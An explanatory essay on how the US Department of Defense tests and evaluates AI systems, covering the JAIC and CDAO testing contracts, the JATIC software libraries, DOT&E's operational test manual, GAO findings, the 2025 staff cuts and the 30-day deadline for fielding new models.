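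Her office also arranged for other parts of the Pentagon to hire outside testers. Nextgov's *JAIC Seeks Test and Evaluation Services for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that in February 2021 the JAIC asked for bids on a shared purchasing agreement with a ceiling of more than $249 million. Pinelis said that such contracts would connect vendors with the troops and help new technology avoid the "valley of death", where promising prototypes run out of money before anyone fields them.

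A year later the Pentagon chose 79 companies, 44 of them small businesses, and each could receive up to $15 million (Pomerleau 2022, *Pentagon’s AI center awards contracts to 79 companies*). Their services ranged from preparing datasets to operational testing. Pinelis's slides from the previous October also included adversarial testing and tests for emergent behavior, which are not in Pomerleau's list. The JAIC said the agreement would establish performance metrics and best practices for automated testing.

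CDAO says in its leaflet *Test and Evaluation Services* that placing an order should take less than 90 days. A model updated monthly may change three times in that period, so a program would have to order tests of future versions in advance.

The CDAO has since put much of the automation into the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a collection of software libraries for testers. The libraries use a common format for models, data and metrics, so a tester can run a new version through the same tests without rewriting them. They also connect to the software that developers use to train and track their models, which lets a test plan run automatically whenever a new version arrives.

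JATIC is still active. In November 2024 Kitware, one of its developers, received a further $2.2 million to work on two toolkits, one that explains a model's predictions and one that tests its robustness (Kitware, 2024). In August 2026 the developer ARiA released version 1.1.0 of DataEval, a library that checks datasets and monitors deployed models for drift. It can also find near-duplicate images, which inflate test scores.

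The testing tools need retesting too. According to the release notes for *v1.0.4* of NRTK, Kitware's robustness toolkit, the toolkit has met the first level of JATIC's maturity standards, but that release also fixed a fault that could give images the wrong names. Such a fault could spoil an image-by-image comparison of two versions of a model, so testers should run both with the same release of the tools.

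JATIC covers only the laboratory step, and the CDAO chose to start with models that classify images or detect objects in them. DataEval's developers still describe it as a computer vision tool. It can help a drone unit compare two detectors, but it was not designed to test an office's chatbot after a change of supplier.

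## How far has the Pentagon changed its test phases?

In October 2021, the JAIC and DOT&E were drafting a joint roadmap for testing AI. Pinelis listed its seven aims on a slide, and the first was to build testing into a system's whole life. The others included better test methods, shared infrastructure and a workforce that understood both AI and testing. Another slide's rough timetable had the new methods spreading through the whole department within about two years, which she said would take policy and coordination.

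Eight months later, at the National Academies workshop in June 2022, Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the JAIC's first director, asked Pinelis how the shift away from separate developmental and operational testing was going. She replied that people had discussed integrated testing for a long time but had not yet implemented it. In integrated testing, developmental and operational testers plan together and share data, so a flight that checks a drone's camera can also provide evidence about the mission.

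### Who pays and who decides

Other speakers at the workshop described obstacles that better test methods would not remove. Jacob Martinez said that the 47th Cyberspace Test Squadron works mainly for fees, and that new technical ideas usually wait two or three years for acceptance and funding. Marshall Kendrick, who tests command-and-control systems for the Air Force, pointed out that a fee-for-service organization needs a contract before it can hire people, assign them or build anything. This arrangement suits a single large test with a date and a budget, but not a model that is slowly getting worse in the field, because customers don't order tests for problems they haven't noticed.

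Responsibility was also unclear. Martinez said that the end user ultimately takes the risk, while Shanahan thought the Air Force still had to settle "who owns what part" of the problem. The workshop's committee agreed with him in its full study, the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023). The study found that nobody below the Secretary of the Air Force and the chiefs of the Air and Space Forces had the authority to make the necessary changes, and recommended giving that authority to one general or senior civilian. It also noted that the Pentagon's general instruction on testing did not discuss AI.

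### Testing as a continuum

The most ambitious plan for merging the phases came from Pentagon test officials. *Test and Evaluation as a Continuum* (Collins and Senechal, 2023) proposed that testing inform decisions from the first analysis of a mission until the end of a system's service. Christopher Collins headed the Pentagon office for developmental testing, and Kenneth Senechal directed testing at the Naval Air Systems Command.

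Collins and Senechal object to the traditional order of testing mainly because it reveals problems too late. By the time operational testers find a serious fault, the program often has no time or money to fix it, so it delivers less than promised. They add that the traditional order does not explicitly account for AI systems that learn and change after fielding.

Under their plan, mission engineers, systems engineers and testers would work in parallel from the start, and one evaluation framework would replace the separate ones for developmental and operational testing. Mission engineers work out a mission's tasks and the equipment those tasks need, systems engineers design the equipment, and testers measure how well it performs. For a drone that looks for vehicles, testers would try the first prototype in the haze and at the altitudes that the mission involves, instead of leaving those conditions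 for the end.

Developmental and operational tests would remain, with operational testing still the culmination. Live open-air tests would also continue. For systems that keep learning, Collins and Senechal want repeated testing to continue through fielding and sustainment.

This is close to Pinelis's view, though she said "cradle to grave" and they say "continuum". She too wanted small early tests that build toward the formal operational test. But her argument starts from AI and the small fraction of conditions that testers can cover, while theirs applies to every kind of weapon. They also rely much more on digital models of the system and its surroundings, which they call the most critical enabler of the plan.

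This reliance is risky for AI because engineers have no good theory of which images a neural network will misread. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* reports a related problem that Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) described in a DARPA program for autonomous dogfighting. The software easily beat a human pilot in simulation, but when DARPA put it in a real aircraft, the safety pilots switched it off because of the novel maneuvers that had excited its developers.

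The continuum has remained mostly a plan. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (December 2025) found that the Pentagon had neither written it into policy nor adopted it in practice. An official said that Collins's office was still looking for programs that would try it out. GAO also checked eight weapons programs for four practices it recommends, including involving testers early and testing repeatedly, and found no evidence that the programs had put them into operation. It made 13 recommendations for policy changes. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

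### What testers must do and what they may do

GAO concentrated on policy because programs have to follow it, while they can generally ignore guidance. The Pentagon's main document on developmental testing of AI, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook*, is guidance. Collins signed it in February 2025, and it is meant to help government test teams plan their work.

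The guidebook lists the rapid pace of change in AI systems as one reason testers struggle to generalize from particular tests. Developers keep refining a machine learning model, so testers should join them at the beginning and keep evaluating the model to make sure the fielded system still fits its purpose. The guidebook also calls for "continuous validation" of fielded systems that learn or that developers update in short cycles. It presents all this as part of the continuum, which is now called "developmental Test and Evaluation as a Continuum". The addition of "developmental" matches the limits of Collins's authority, since DOT&E sets the policy for operational testing.

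DOT&E has gone further and issued binding rules. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) took effect in December 2024 and covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. DOT&E still lists it among its current policies in DOT&E's *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information*. Several of its requirements concern the period after fielding:

- The program manager must write a plan for sustainment, including the criteria that will trigger new operational tests.
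- The test strategy must include a plan for monitoring the system, and must identify the measures that testers will need to evaluate again when sensors, data or threats change.
- Test plans must explain when and how often developers train the model, and what regression testing each round of training requires.
- Test organizations must enable "timely detection of data drift" and support ways of returning to an earlier version if a new one causes problems.
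- They must also keep some test data away from the developers, as Pinelis's office did.

Other passages are only advisory. Operational testers "may" test the model on its own before they test the whole system, and "may" enlarge the independent test data over time. Training and test data "should" represent real operations.

Even the binding passages leave the most important choices to each program. A manager has to write down what will trigger a retest, but the manual sets no threshold. One manager could require new tests after a five-point drop in detection and another after a twenty-point drop, and both would comply. This flexibility is reasonable, because a drop that hardly matters in a maintenance tool could be disastrous in a targeting system. But it means someone outside the program has to check whether the chosen trigger makes sense.

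The manual also does not apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. DOT&E plans to extend it when test procedures for these systems mature. Collins's guidebook likewise leaves generative AI to later releases. The two documents therefore suit image detectors much better than the chatbots and agents the Pentagon has since been adopting. The Department of Defense (2025) issued a companion guidebook on developmental testing of autonomous systems in September 2025.

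### Fewer people to check the tests

Less than six months after the manual took effect, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts at the office that had written it. In a memo of May 27, 2025, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, he limited the office to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel, ended its contractor support within seven days, and told it to drop any work that the law did not require. Hegseth wrote that a review had found redundant functions that slowed weapons delivery, and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year.

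Reports differ on the size of the cut because some count posts and others count people. DOT&E had 126 authorized civilian posts, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), but only 82 civilians worked there, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025).

The number of programs that DOT&E oversees also fell, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some of the programs removed had finished testing, some had been canceled or merged, and DOT&E decided that others no longer needed oversight. Cutting the number of civilians from 82 to 30 would still raise the number of programs per civilian from about three to nearly six.

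GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reviewed the results the following June. The reorganization had streamlined some processes, but the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs. According to Defense News, GAO warned that weapons could reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls", though it did not identify a case where this had happened. The office had also closed its directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, and set up new units for cyber and space.

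DOT&E mostly oversees operational tests rather than running them. The Army, Navy and Air Force have their own test organizations, which still exist. The cuts therefore mainly reduced the number of people outside the services who can reject a weak test plan or notice what a report leaves out. DOT&E's coverage was already thin for the Pentagon's faster route for prototyping and fielding new equipment. As of February 2026, it oversaw 15 of about 110 such efforts, and some of its staff feared that the services could use this route to avoid tests required by law.

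In 2025, the Pentagon also put the under secretary for research and engineering in charge of the CDAO, which had reported directly to the deputy secretary. A critic quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* thought the force would take this to mean that AI "isn't a priority". Andrew Mapes, a senior CDAO official, said the change had let the office work much faster, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). It also put the CDAO under the same official as Collins's office, which could make it easier for the two offices to agree on test methods.

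But the CDAO's side of the work is also short of people. GAO found that the office overseeing responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, Oliverio reported that October. Responsible AI is the other half of what Pinelis calls AI assurance.

### Thirty days to field a new model

While the number of overseers fell, the Pentagon set a deadline that will make models change more often. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth told the CDAO to arrange with AI vendors to make their latest models available within 30 days of public release. The memo, quoted in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), makes this "a primary procurement criterion". President Trump's National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 repeated the one-month deadline in June, according to Kane and Chaudhry. It also made assurance one of its four pillars, but did not name an office to provide it or direct money to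 the work.

Thirty days is very little time for testing. At ten trials a day, the 300 failure-free trials needed to show a failure rate below about 1% would take the whole month. Courtney, a Navy lieutenant who studied AI purchasing in three services, found that just getting permission to run new software on a military network routinely takes three to six months. The services also have no common standard for evidence, so a model the Air Force has certified may need a completely new evaluation in the Navy. The number of vendors approved for the most secret networks rose from one to eight in May. If each released four models a year, testers would receive a new one every eleven or twelve days.

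Hegseth's memo also created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive requirements not set by law. Kane and Chaudhry report that this power extends to testing. The law requires DOT&E to approve operational test plans for major programs, so the board can't waive that approval. But the manual's rules on monitoring and drift are department policy, so the board could apparently waive many of them.

Congress, by contrast, used the fiscal 2026 defense act to require the Pentagon to set up a team by June 2026 to develop a department-wide framework for assessing AI models, including performance standards and test procedures. If the framework covers generative AI, it could fill the largest gap in the current rules.

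### The case for speed and the case for testers

Hegseth has defended the changes as a choice between two risks. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said in November 2025, according to Defense News. In his January memo, he applied the same reasoning to AI, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Troops are in danger while they wait years for a useful tool. GAO found that 79 major programs expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first usable version. An AI model would be far out of date by then.

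Pinelis's own argument partly supports fielding AI quickly. If testers can learn certain things only from a system in use, fielding it early to a few units lets them learn those things sooner. That works only if the units record what happens and can take the system out of use. In her 2021 slides, she called testing a possible advantage over rivals and argued that the United States did not need to be the fastest to develop AI, as long as it was "fast enough and better".

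Shanahan also wants faster updates, but he doubts the test system can handle them. At the launch of a CNAS report by Wallin, he said the Pentagon "is not well postured yet" for testing AI, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. The military is very good at testing software that changes in large blocks every couple of years, he said, but AI updates may come within hours or days. Without updates, a model goes stale and can become worse than no AI at all. He also warned that if competition with China becomes a reason to field systems as fast as possible, the military will discover their faults in battle. Wallin also worried about too much process, and said an AI system for personnel paperwork should not face the same tests as a weapon.

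Missy Cummings gave a much sharper warning on her panel with Pinelis, held some time between the May 2025 DOT&E cuts and February 2026. According to AFCEA, she called putting generative AI inside a weapon "the dumbest idea I have ever heard" and said it would kill people. She objected to using it in any safety-critical system, especially if no part of the government could check that the system met basic requirements.

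The government has not lost that ability entirely, since the services still have their test organizations. But her warning is strongest for generative AI, because neither the operational test manual nor the developmental guidebook covers it yet. The military already uses such models to help decide what to strike. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used Claude, through the Maven Smart System, to generate and prioritize about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran. An error in a target list can kill people if nobody catches it, even though the model was not inside a weapon.

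Pinelis made more modest, practical proposals on the panel. Her call for the government to enforce its test policies addresses the weakness GAO found in relying on optional guidance. Early, repeatable tests and shared infrastructure would also make a 30-day deadline less unrealistic, because testers could have the data and software ready before a new model arrived.

### Can developers test their own updates?

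Continuous testing brings testers and developers closer together, which makes it harder for testers to stay independent. Pinelis wanted them on the same team so that developers would hear about faults quickly. But a tester on that team may answer to a manager who has promised a delivery date.

Developers can do much of the daily testing without an outsider. They can run automated regression tests on every new version, and they have good reason to want the results. But there is a problem when the same team also decides which results to report. Suppose a test wrongly passes an inadequate model 5% of the time, and a team tries twelve inadequate versions in a year. The chance that at least one of them passes is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. A commander who sees only the pass has no reason to ask for the retest that all twelve results would justify.

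An independent tester needs to control some of the test data, see every result and be able to object if the trigger for retesting is too weak. The services' operational test organizations can do much of this, and under the manual they are already responsible for withholding data. Contractors can supply more staff, but a company that depends on a program for its next order may hesitate to report poor results. DOT&E could check a sample of programs instead of following every update, if it kept enough people who understand AI.

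Shanahan has suggested training some troops as AI testers within their units, perhaps with a special patch like those worn by graduates of the Air Force Weapons School. They would be close to the problem and have a strong interest in knowing whether the system worked. One tester would check too few vehicles to notice a decline, but fifty testers, each checking ten vehicles a week with the same version of the system, could reveal a drop from 90% to 85%. Someone outside the program would still have to collect and analyze their results.
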